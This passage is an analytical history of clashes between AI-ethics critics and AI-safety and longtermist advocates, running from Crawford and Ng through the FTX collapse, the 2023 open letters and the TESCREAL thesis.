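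Crawford ends the article, in a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, by writing that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom a superintelligent predator was perhaps the biggest threat, but that for people who already face bias "the threats are here". This plausibly explains why some dangers get more attention than others. It doesn't show that the threat from superintelligence is imaginary, and an AI that killed everyone would also kill people who face discrimination.

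In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published that October, Crawford and Calo (2016) applied the distraction argument to researchers, who they thought were neglecting the risks of systems already in use. Some early evidence suggests that policymakers, at least, were not distracted. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, cites a report that many speakers at a series of White House events on AI in 2016 wanted to put short-term concerns first. Researchers did not test the argument properly until years later.

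Crawford's article contrasts problems that exist "today" with a looming threat that others had predicted, and it also makes no forecast of its own. Its claim about present problems has held up, but by 2026 the threat was no longer so clearly just a prediction, because engineers were already working to keep untrustworthy models under control.

### Overpopulation on Mars and the Luddite Award

People who wanted more AI had a different complaint. Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version in an interview that Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) lists under 27 February 2015. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about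 it yet.

In effect, this is an argument about tractability, the third of 80,000 Hours' tests. Ng backed it with a technical claim, reported in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that translation software had already "read" far more Chinese and English than any person could in a lifetime but still translated much worse than people did. Ng concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and that evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away.

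In a Quora answer that HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, Ng also argued that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom", when job displacement was the more notable problem. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he repeated the Mars comparison and the warning about jobs at a conference in March 2016. Policymakers can't have misallocated much, since the whole AI safety field had only a few million dollars a year.

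Ng's timescale has proved to be the weakest part of his argument. Within about a decade, systems built largely by scaling up and refining the methods he thought insufficient were translating fluently and doing a large share of skilled programming. This removes his reason for not working on the problem, though it doesn't prove that AI will turn on people.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was more combative. It gave an annual Luddite Award, named after the legendary leader of the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early 19th century. The ten nominees that ITIF (2015) listed in December 2015 included "alarmists" who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse", campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, and states that had banned red-light cameras. ITIF (2016) announced in January that the "alarmists" had won with 27% of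 a public vote.

ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that few people had invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research. He objected to their talk of "sci-fi doomsday scenarios", which he argued would frighten the public and policymakers into supporting less research, and so slow growth in productivity and wages. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* (2016) warned that such name-calling invited a rival "Frankenstein Award" for reckless enthusiasts, though it admitted that hardly anyone had noticed ITIF's prize.

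Atkinson (2016), in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths*, set out the reasoning in June, the same month as Crawford's article, and also rejected Crawford's concerns. He argued that AI would not change the overall number of jobs and would usually be less biased than people. He dismissed the fear of extermination, writing that we would be lucky if machines became "smart enough to make us a sandwich". He argued that chips were improving more slowly and that progress outside deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks) was modest. Even if human-level AI became possible, he thought, people would never build it unless it was largely safe.

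Atkinson's forecast was wrong, mainly because deep learning was enough to produce most of the progress he thought unlikely. His claim about safety assumes that developers can tell in advance whether a system is safe, and that competition won't push them to release an unsafe one. People in the AI safety camp doubt these two assumptions most.

ITIF wanted the government to spend more on AI research, including work to make AI safer, and to deal with risks if and when they arose. It was not libertarian, and its complaint lacked much of what accelerationists would add later, such as the accusation that people were using fear to win rules that protect large firms.

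### Proposals for a truce

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thought the two sides were wasting energy arguing with each other. Baum (2016) argued that some actions would reduce both kinds of risk, and he developed this into a plan in the 2018 paper, which divides AI experts into "presentists", such as Crawford and Ng, and "futurists", such as Bostrom. In an earlier exchange between the two sides, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away wasn't worth attention, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that it could be.

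Baum noticed that the two sides share the moral premise that every life counts equally, which makes racial bias in sentencing wrong. But if future lives count equally too, and there are vastly more of them, the same premise can lead someone to neglect that bias in favour of preventing a catastrophe that may never happen. He proposed instead distinguishing people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from those who develop it to benefit society.

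He advised starting with present harms, because AI researchers and officials already cared about them. He hoped that researchers who got used to thinking about the social effects of current software would keep doing so as more distant technology arrived. He also wanted more technical work that was useful on any timescale. His example was a 2016 paper on preventing unintended harm from AI systems, whose lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. On policy, he suggested bringing more AI experts into government and writing rules general enough to outlast changes in the technology, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". That rule is so vague that every company could claim to be following it.

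In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued more briefly that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. They said that people worried about the distant future should care about current policies and collaborations, because these could significantly affect what happens later. People working on privacy or bias could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. Baum and ÓhÉigeartaigh both worked at institutes that study catastrophic risks, so the attempts at reconciliation came largely from the long-term side.

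Two later papers developed the idea. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term" and argued that a clearer account of priorities would help researchers find neglected problems. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for a deal in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, one camp might support compulsory testing of AI systems because of discrimination, and the other because of extinction. This could work for laws, which both camps can support at once. It helps less with a donor's budget, because money spent on one camp's work is not available for the other's. It also doesn't address the objection, raised by critics like Srinivasan, to donors having so much say.

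## The left critique of longtermism and the collapse of FTX, 2020 to 2022

None of these proposals produced a truce. On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced that the company had fired her. Google says she resigned. Gebru was known for helping to show that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. Her departure followed a dispute over a paper about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict likely sequences of words. According to TIME, she had refused a demand to take her name off the paper.

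Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including recent work on making models more energy-efficient. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found 128 references in the draft, including some to such work. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described four problems with ever larger models:

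- **Cost.** Training one model with an automated search for the best design emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for an average person. The people most exposed to climate change are often the least likely to benefit. Nobody was building models of that size for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives.
- **Data.** Text from the internet overrepresents young people, rich countries and bigoted opinions, and there is too much of it for anyone to check. Developers should collect only as much as they can document.
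- **Misdirected research.** Models can pass tests of language understanding by exploiting patterns in the wording, which draws effort away from other approaches.
- **False meaning.** A model stitches words together by probability "without any reference to meaning", like a parrot, but people read meaning into the result. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

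The points about data and false meaning have held up well. The claim that such systems understand nothing has been a poor guide to what they can do, since their successors can program skillfully, whether or not that counts as understanding.

The paper, which was not about extinction or effective altruism, matters to the backlash mainly because of Gebru's dismissal. To many on the left, the dismissal looked like proof that the danger lay in the companies and not in some future machine. Some effective altruists sympathised. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors* calls the dismissal unfair and describes people like Gebru as natural allies, but regrets that she had tweeted about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit".

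### Torres on harm to living people

The first of four critiques from this period came from a former believer. Émile Torres, a philosopher who then published as Phil Torres, had written a book defending longtermist ideas and had been a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Torres set out the case against longtermism in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). It can be reconstructed like this:

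1. Future lives matter as much as present ones, and bringing a happy person into existence is as good as saving someone.
2. There could be an enormous number of future lives, from 10¹⁴ on a cautious estimate to 10⁵⁸ if computers can run minds.
3. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is therefore worth more than huge numbers of living people.
4. The right action is the one with the highest expected value, whatever it does to people along the way.
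5. Longtermism can therefore excuse grave harm to living people.

Torres's later Aeon essay, *Against longtermism*, called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres drew on Häggström, who had worried about a scenario in which the CIA tells a US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, removing that risk would save an expected ten billion lives. A president who trusted this arithmetic would kill everyone in Germany, about 80 million people, to remove it.

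Longtermists have defended the first three steps in print. Torres quotes Greaves and MacAskill's remark that short-run effects often "act as little more than tie-breakers". But longtermists reject the fourth step. Greaves and MacAskill apply their argument to spending and careers, and they limit the moral duty to situations where fulfilling it would not violate a serious moral constraint, such as the rule against killing. In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord warned readers never to think that high stakes justify acting without integrity.

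Torres's quotations are also sometimes unfair. The essay quotes Bostrom as saying that priorities "one, two, three, and four" should be to reduce existential risk, but Bostrom's sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", so it describes what follows from one moral theory. Haydn Belfield replied to an earlier booklet by Torres in *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*. He accepted many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argued that they do not apply to Ord, Greaves and MacAskill.

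Torres also moves too quickly from failing to help people to harming them. In one example, Greaves and MacAskill face two buttons. The first saves a million living people, and the second very slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ people will exist. On their view the two are equally good. That is hard to accept, but pressing the second button kills nobody. Torres needs the fourth step to get from this example to bombing Germany.

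The first three steps alone still support a milder conclusion, that longtermism can justify neglecting living people. Torres quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who wrote in 2013 that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more. Ord put the existential risk from climate change at one in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI, so a strict longtermist would spend far less on the climate. Singer shares some of this concern, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022) quotes him warning that viewing present problems through the lens of existential risk can make them seem smaller. Effective altruist donors had not abandoned the living, since most of Moskovitz and Tuna's money was going to other causes,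 much of it to global health. But they gave this way because they spread their giving across several worldviews, and strong longtermism alone would not have required it.

### Crary on institutions

The philosopher Alice Crary objected to effective altruism's whole method, so her critique, unlike Torres's, also applies to effective altruists who give only to malaria nets. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary (2021) argues that effective altruists rank actions by their measurable effects on well-being, which favours simple projects with quick results. She adds that economic and political institutions cause much of the world's suffering, and that the collective efforts needed to change them rarely show up in such measurements. She concludes that, because money follows the rankings, the movement deprives efforts at deeper change of funding and helps to sustain harmful institutions.

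Her main example comes from animal welfare. In 2019 Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates charities on effective altruist principles, gave its top two ratings to nine groups. Eight worked on farmed animals, and of those, six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming while only two aimed to change the system. The evaluator said it was more confident about the short-term effects of welfare reforms than about the long-term effects of systemic change.

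Defenders such as the philosophers Brian Berkey, Jeff Sebo and Singer replied that nothing in effective altruism rules out political change. If a protest movement does more good than a welfare campaign, they argued, effective altruists should fund the protest. Crary accepts this reply up to a point, but her deeper objection is that there is no single scale of "most good". She argues that sometimes the right thing is to give people what they are owed even though something else would make them better off, and that this is then the best outcome, rather than a worse one that fairness obliges us to accept. She thinks people can recognise such cases only by engaging with the situation, not from a detached "god's eye" view.

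If Crary is right, ranking AI safety against malaria nets makes no sense. But donors with limited money still have to choose, and she gives them little help in deciding which grassroots group to fund. She also doesn't show that the groups she prefers do more for animals, and she concedes that welfare reforms can reduce suffering and might hasten the end of factory farming.

Her complaint about measurement also applies poorly to AI safety, because nobody has hard evidence on its cost-effectiveness and its supporters fund it anyway. Her later essay, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, argues instead that longtermism leaves harmful economic structures unexamined and owes its success to its compatibility with them. That compatibility helps explain why rich people fund longtermism, but it doesn't make longtermism false. The criticism still has some force, since donors worried about AI bought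 shares in an AI company, and few of them asked whether private companies should be building such systems.

### Cremer and Kemp on who decides

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked inside the field they criticised, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They did not want research on extinction to stop. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue, in outline:

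1. An existential risk threatens humanity's "potential", and nobody can identify such risks without deciding what that potential is.
2. The field's dominant answer rests on values that few people share.
3. Millionaires and billionaires provide a disproportionate share of the field's money, and often advise it as well.
4. A small, unrepresentative group is therefore deciding which risks count for everyone.

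They call the dominant answer the "techno-utopian approach". It combines strong longtermism with transhumanism (the view that there is value in humans becoming more than human) and total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize total well-being). In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some of those would be total utilitarians. Yet under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, even though most people would probably call it a success.

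Cremer and Kemp think these values affect policy. Ord considered AI the largest existential risk but recommended research to make it safe rather than delaying or stopping it. Cremer and Kemp point out that people in the same field readily consider bans on dangerous biology, and suspect that AI gets gentler treatment because the utopia depends on it. Bostrom had discussed preventing catastrophes through worldwide surveillance, in which everyone might wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Governments have often used emergencies to grab power, and extinction would be the largest emergency. Cremer and Kemp propose that citizens' assemblies examine such recommendations before anyone adopts them.

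The claim about definitions still holds, at least for anything short of extinction. It is a weaker objection to AI safety, because people with almost any values want to avoid being killed by a machine. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that extinction is much easier to agree about than "potential". Their complaint about gentle treatment is out of date now that Yudkowsky and others demand a global ban.

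The claim about donors is right, and Cremer went further in her post about the paper, which she titled *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending funders. She added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." MacAskill replied that it pained him to hear this and offered to help fund critics of longtermism. Someone else assured her that whoever had given the warning did not speak for Open Philanthropy. One commenter complained that the paper asserted more than it argued and ignored the difficulty of giving future generations a vote.

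There is evidence that people feared retaliation, but none that it occurred. The fear alone could still distort research. If anything, the funders' assurances that criticism was safe confirm how much power they had, because nobody would need to ask a few people for such assurances in a field with many independent sources of money.

### Gebru on the race

Gebru's essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (WIRED, 2022) appeared on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gebru and Torres would later join forces against seven ideologies that they call TESCREAL, but this essay concentrates on money:

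1. Billionaires close to effective altruism funded OpenAI and Anthropic in the name of safety.
2. OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 set off a race to build larger models.
3. The race harms marginalised people, because the models spread bias and disinformation and companies drop safeguards to keep up.
4. Effective altruist money therefore helped to start the kind of race that the movement says it fears.

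As an example of dropped safeguards, Gebru cites OpenAI's restriction on sharing realistic generated faces on social media, which the company lifted after competitors such as Stability AI called such measures "paternalistic".

The claim about how the race began is the weak point. *Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru co-wrote, describes institutions "seemingly competing" to build larger models since 2018. It lists Google's BERT at 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), Nvidia's MegatronLM at 8.3 billion and Microsoft's T-NLG at 17 billion, all before GPT-3 reached 175 billion. OpenAI was one of the competitors and didn't start the race alone, but it is fair to say that it sped the race up, because GPT-3 was about ten times the size of T-NLG.

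Effective altruists also paid for less of OpenAI than Gebru implies. She names Musk and Thiel among the backers who pledged $1 billion in 2015. Both men had spoken at effective altruist conferences, but that doesn't make them effective altruists. Open Philanthropy's $30 million equaled 3% of that pledge, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, the year before GPT-3. Her claim is stronger for Anthropic, which had raised $704 million by 2022, with roughly $500 million, or about 70%, coming from FTX alone.

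Open Philanthropy defended its grant to OpenAI by saying that it bought a seat on the board and a say in safety. A defender could add that Google and Microsoft would have built large models anyway, so it was better to have cautious people among the leading developers. Gebru doesn't answer this argument, and it is hard to test. But the defence assumes that cautious people stay cautious when they compete, and Gebru's example of the faces suggests otherwise. Yudkowsky, who shares few of her other views, has also condemned the founding of OpenAI for speeding up the race. So the premise that safety money helped to build the competitors is sound, though the race would probably have happened without it.

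Effective altruists received Gebru's essay more coldly than they had received Srinivasan's review in 2015. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a database of "misinformation" about the movement. Another user thought the database would be a waste of time, mainly because smart people would see through "bad-faith hit-pieces". A third user thought that Gebru was wrong about the movement's motives, but that the best response would be to work on the harms she described.

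### Ten million dollars in Oregon

By then Bankman-Fried had tried to buy influence more directly. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy at the Future of Humanity Institute, ran for Congress in Oregon's new sixth district, mainly on preventing pandemics. Protect Our Future, a super PAC largely funded by Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting him. Super PACs are US political committees that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Flynn's rivals criticized the spending, which was extraordinary for a House primary.

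Flynn lost the Democratic primary in May to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, with about 18% of the vote to her 37%. He received about 13,000 votes, so the super PAC had spent more than $750 per vote.

The campaign weakens the claim that effective altruists avoid politics, though trying to elect a congressman falls far short of the structural change Crary wants. It fits Cremer and Kemp's argument much better, because one donor decided that Congress needed an advocate for pandemic prevention and paid for most of the effort to elect one. The result also supports their proposed remedy, because the voters had the final decision and chose someone else.

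### What the fraud showed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Customers had rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX couldn't pay them because Bankman-Fried had let Alameda, his trading firm, use billions of dollars of their money. The staff of his Future Fund resigned that week. A jury convicted him in November 2023 on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Prosecutors said he had used stolen deposits for more than $100 million in political donations.

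The collapse supported Cremer's warning about relying on a few rich donors. Charities that had planned around money promised by FTX suddenly lost it, and some had to give back what they had already received. Effective Ventures, the group behind 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

The collapse of FTX also exposed poor governance in effective altruism. Eleven months earlier, Cremer had called for more sources of funding, open funding decisions and protection for whistle-blowers. After the bankruptcy, Cremer warned in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that ideas which pass easily between friendly institutions escape the checks that normally limit favours and bias. Charlotte Alter reported in TIME in March 2023 that several of the movement's leaders, including MacAskill, had been warned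 about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before the collapse. Cremer's reforms might have made those warnings harder to ignore, but they probably wouldn't have uncovered the missing deposits, which professional investors with hundreds of millions of dollars in FTX also failed to notice.

Whether the philosophy contributed to the fraud is harder to judge. MacAskill had encouraged the young Bankman-Fried to "earn to give", meaning to take a highly paid job in order to donate, and he advised the Future Fund. When FTX failed, he said that effective altruists should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means, and cited his own book and Ord's to show they had said so before. But Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in his utilitarianism. Bankman-Fried told the economist Tyler Cowen in a 2022 interview that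 he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and would keep on betting. Each round has a positive expected value, but the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is about 0.1%.

The defence against Torres was that longtermists don't accept the fourth step of the argument, but one of their biggest donors apparently did. This is only one case, though, and plenty of people commit fraud without any interest in the far future. Cremer, who had reason to blame the ideas, did not treat longtermism or utilitarianism as the main cause, according to a reader's summary in a discussion started by Milan Griffes (2023).

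The fraud is not evidence either way on whether AI could escape human control, which depends on how the systems work and how people use them. The arguments on both sides also predate FTX. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* five years before the company opened, and Ng made his joke about Mars four years before. FTX's money affected how many people could work on the question and how widely their warnings spread. That is a reason to examine more closely who funded a forecast, but not to assume that the forecast is wrong.

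## Open letters, the distraction argument and the TESCREAL thesis, 2023 to 2024

ChatGPT came out the month FTX collapsed and brought the argument about AI and extinction to a much larger public. During 2023 both sides tried to win that public over with open letters.

### The pause letter

In late March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research.

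More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders initially signed the letter, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The number of signatories later reached 31,810, but no leading lab paused.

The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, among other works, as evidence of AI's risks, which displeased the researchers who wrote the paper. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

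Gebru and her co-authors published a joint reply on 31 March through DAIR, the research institute she founded after leaving Google (DAIR, 2023). They called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of AI systems already in use, which they listed as worker exploitation, data theft, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as immigrants under automated border surveillance and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output.

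The reply overstates its case in claiming that the pause letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms". The letter's first concerns are propaganda and lost jobs, and the reply itself endorses the letter's proposal on watermarks. But the reply has a point about the main demand. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. Those were the systems causing the harms that DAIR had listed.

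### Extinction in one sentence

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a 22-word statement. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't propose a law or a pause.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had more than 350 signatories at its release (Goudarzi, 2023). They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, who had just left Google. No leader of Meta signed. The list also includes less predictable names, such as the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Marian Rogers Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI.

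*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the next day, asked whether the signatories really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, it argued, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This argument is awkward for the executives, who signed and kept building, but it doesn't apply to the professors who signed, because they had no data centres to shut down. The executives could answer that stopping alone would leave the race to less careful rivals, and a defender of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI might argue the same.

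In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, and called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) argued that this was irresponsible. Both had held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were defending their own field, but their argument deserves attention.

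Price and Connelly start from the harm that being wrong would do. Emergency rooms run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one person with a serious heart problem is much worse than a wasted test. Criminal courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price and Connelly think the risk of extinction should be treated the way emergency rooms treat chest pain. NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and they treat that as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI that could wipe out humanity.

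On this reasoning, Nature's editors needed very strong evidence before dismissing the risk, and present harms aren't evidence against it. But the argument doesn't settle how much attention the risk should get. An emergency room can test everyone with chest pain because the tests are fairly cheap, but the critics complained that warnings about extinction drew attention away from present harms.

The largest protest of that kind came on 30 October, two days before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 organisations and individuals told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit was a "missed opportunity". The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups. The signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. They objected to a closed-door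 event about the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that the danger for millions of people was being fired by an algorithm or profiled by postcode by a lender's software. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) notes that the organisers were also due to speak at a separate forum in London the day before the summit.

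They asked for an equal seat at the table for the communities most exposed to AI. They did not ask the government to ignore future risks, and argued that dealing with present risks would lay the foundations for managing future ones. The other side had also softened its position a little. Five days earlier, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice had called for three US policies to address both current and future harms.

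### Four claims in one argument

Critics who call extinction warnings a distraction can mean any of four things:

1. The warnings draw public attention away from present harms.
2. They draw research money away from work on those harms.
3. They displace legislation that would address those harms.
4. Companies use distant risks to avoid liability for what their products do now.

These claims need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false. For example, a company could try to distract regulators and fail, or distract them without intending to.

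BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) makes the distraction argument by asking why anyone would worry about algorithmic bias when facing a robot apocalypse. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* adds that forecasts become less useful the further ahead they go, so public debate should concentrate on real challenges. The argument holds only if the amount of public attention is fixed, so that a story about extinction replaces one about bias. But someone who becomes worried about AI in general may be more willing to hear about both. Price and Connelly considered it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once, and Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued for discussing both. Neither side could settle this by argument, and researchers later tested it with surveys and citation counts.

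Donors to AI safety have diverted money from AI ethics only if they would otherwise have spent it there, so a funding gap alone doesn't establish the claim. Moskovitz and Tuna would most likely have given to causes such as malaria and pandemics instead, so researchers on bias probably lost little funding from them. Gebru has a stronger version of the claim, in which the money mainly diverts researchers. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Torres from July 2023, she recalls that researchers could once avoid people who worried about superintelligence. By 2023, she complains, those people were behind so much of the field's funding that they were preventing her from doing her job.

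The claim about legislation is initially more plausible, because governments can deal with only so much at once. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, one of the organisers of the Bletchley letter, objected that the summit concentrated on apocalyptic risks while British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". But her objection was to a summit, and to establish the claim about legislation, critics would need a bill on present harms that failed or shrank because of extinction warnings. Some proposals in the pause letter would have helped both camps, since stricter liability could also benefit someone harmed by a biased system.

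The claim about companies is partly about motive. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. Gebru's main example is OpenAI, which asked the US Congress for regulation and then suggested that it might leave Europe because of the EU's planned AI law. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, withdrew the threat within days. She also points to Musk, who signed the pause letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. This is reasonable evidence that some companies and founders wanted rules on their own terms, but much weaker evidence about the professors who signed. Meta's leaders didn't sign, although the company faced similar complaints about its products, so the supposed tactic did not appeal to the whole industry.

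None of the four claims establishes whether AI could really cause extinction, but calling that risk a "distraction" assumes that it isn't the larger danger. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of a 10% risk could agree with all four claims and still think it was right to move public attention and money towards AI safety, even if the companies' motives were bad.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres tried to explain why people believe in the danger. If the belief came from ideology rather than evidence, it would be fair to call it a distraction. Their paper *The TESCREAL bundle* appeared in First Monday in April 2024, but they had used the acronym publicly since 2023. Torres said in the Truthdig conversation that they invented it to save space, because describing someone like Bostrom meant listing several movements.

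| Ideology | Central idea | People associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should radically enhance human beings | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Humans should become "posthuman"; the first organised transhumanist movement | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people | Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his early work |
| Cosmism (modern form) | Intelligent life should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
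| Rationalism | People should learn to reason and decide better | Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and reasoning can find where money or work does the most good | William MacAskill, Peter Singer |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority | MacAskill, Bostrom |

They distinguish two waves of eugenics, and Jaiswal (2025) summarises their argument in detail in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. First-wave eugenicists followed the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and tried to change populations over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Second-wave eugenicists hoped that genetic engineering and other new technologies could improve people within a single generation. They argue that transhumanism links the two waves, because first-wave eugenicists developed it. Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was a prominent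 member of the British Eugenics Society.

Gebru and Torres argue that the other six ideologies are closely connected to transhumanism, and that the old prejudices survive in the communities around them. They cite an obsession with IQ and leading figures' approval of the work of Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres also cites Singer's book *Should the Baby Live?*, which defended infanticide for some disabled newborns.

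The other half of the thesis concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task. Goertzel popularized the term in 2007 and, according to Gebru, wanted AGI in order to create posthuman beings. She describes a cycle in which successive groups, driven by hope or fear about AGI, built larger models while saying they were saving humanity. Musk and Thiel funded DeepMind, which promised a beneficial AGI. When Google bought it, Musk and others panicked and founded OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic.

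Gebru and Torres conclude that the pursuit of AGI is inherently unsafe. They argue that a machine meant for every purpose has no defined use, so nobody can design tests to show where it is safe. They want "well-defined, well-scoped systems" and argue that calling AGI a safety project lets companies evade responsibility for present harms.

The paper's strongest argument is that developers can't test a general-purpose model for everything people will do with it. That is still true, and it doesn't depend on any link between eugenics and ideas about the future. But Gebru and Torres also deny that the race to AGI is a scientific or engineering endeavour, which is hard to defend now given how much general-purpose systems can do.

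Their account of the money is also too broad. According to Jaiswal, they say that a group of current and former billionaires has contributed tens of billions of dollars to the TESCREAL bundle. That is many times any credible total for AI safety grants up to 2024, so the figure must include much other spending. The group includes both Moskovitz, who funds AI safety work, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who opposes much of it.

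### Objections to the bundle

The most common objection to the TESCREAL thesis is that it relies on guilt by association. Galton also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which machine learning researchers use every day, but that doesn't make their results eugenic. An idea's origins can be a reason to check it for old prejudices, but not to reject it. Yet *Views on AI aren't binary* records that some AI ethics researchers think the bundle's influence undermines the legitimacy of the whole AI alignment agenda.

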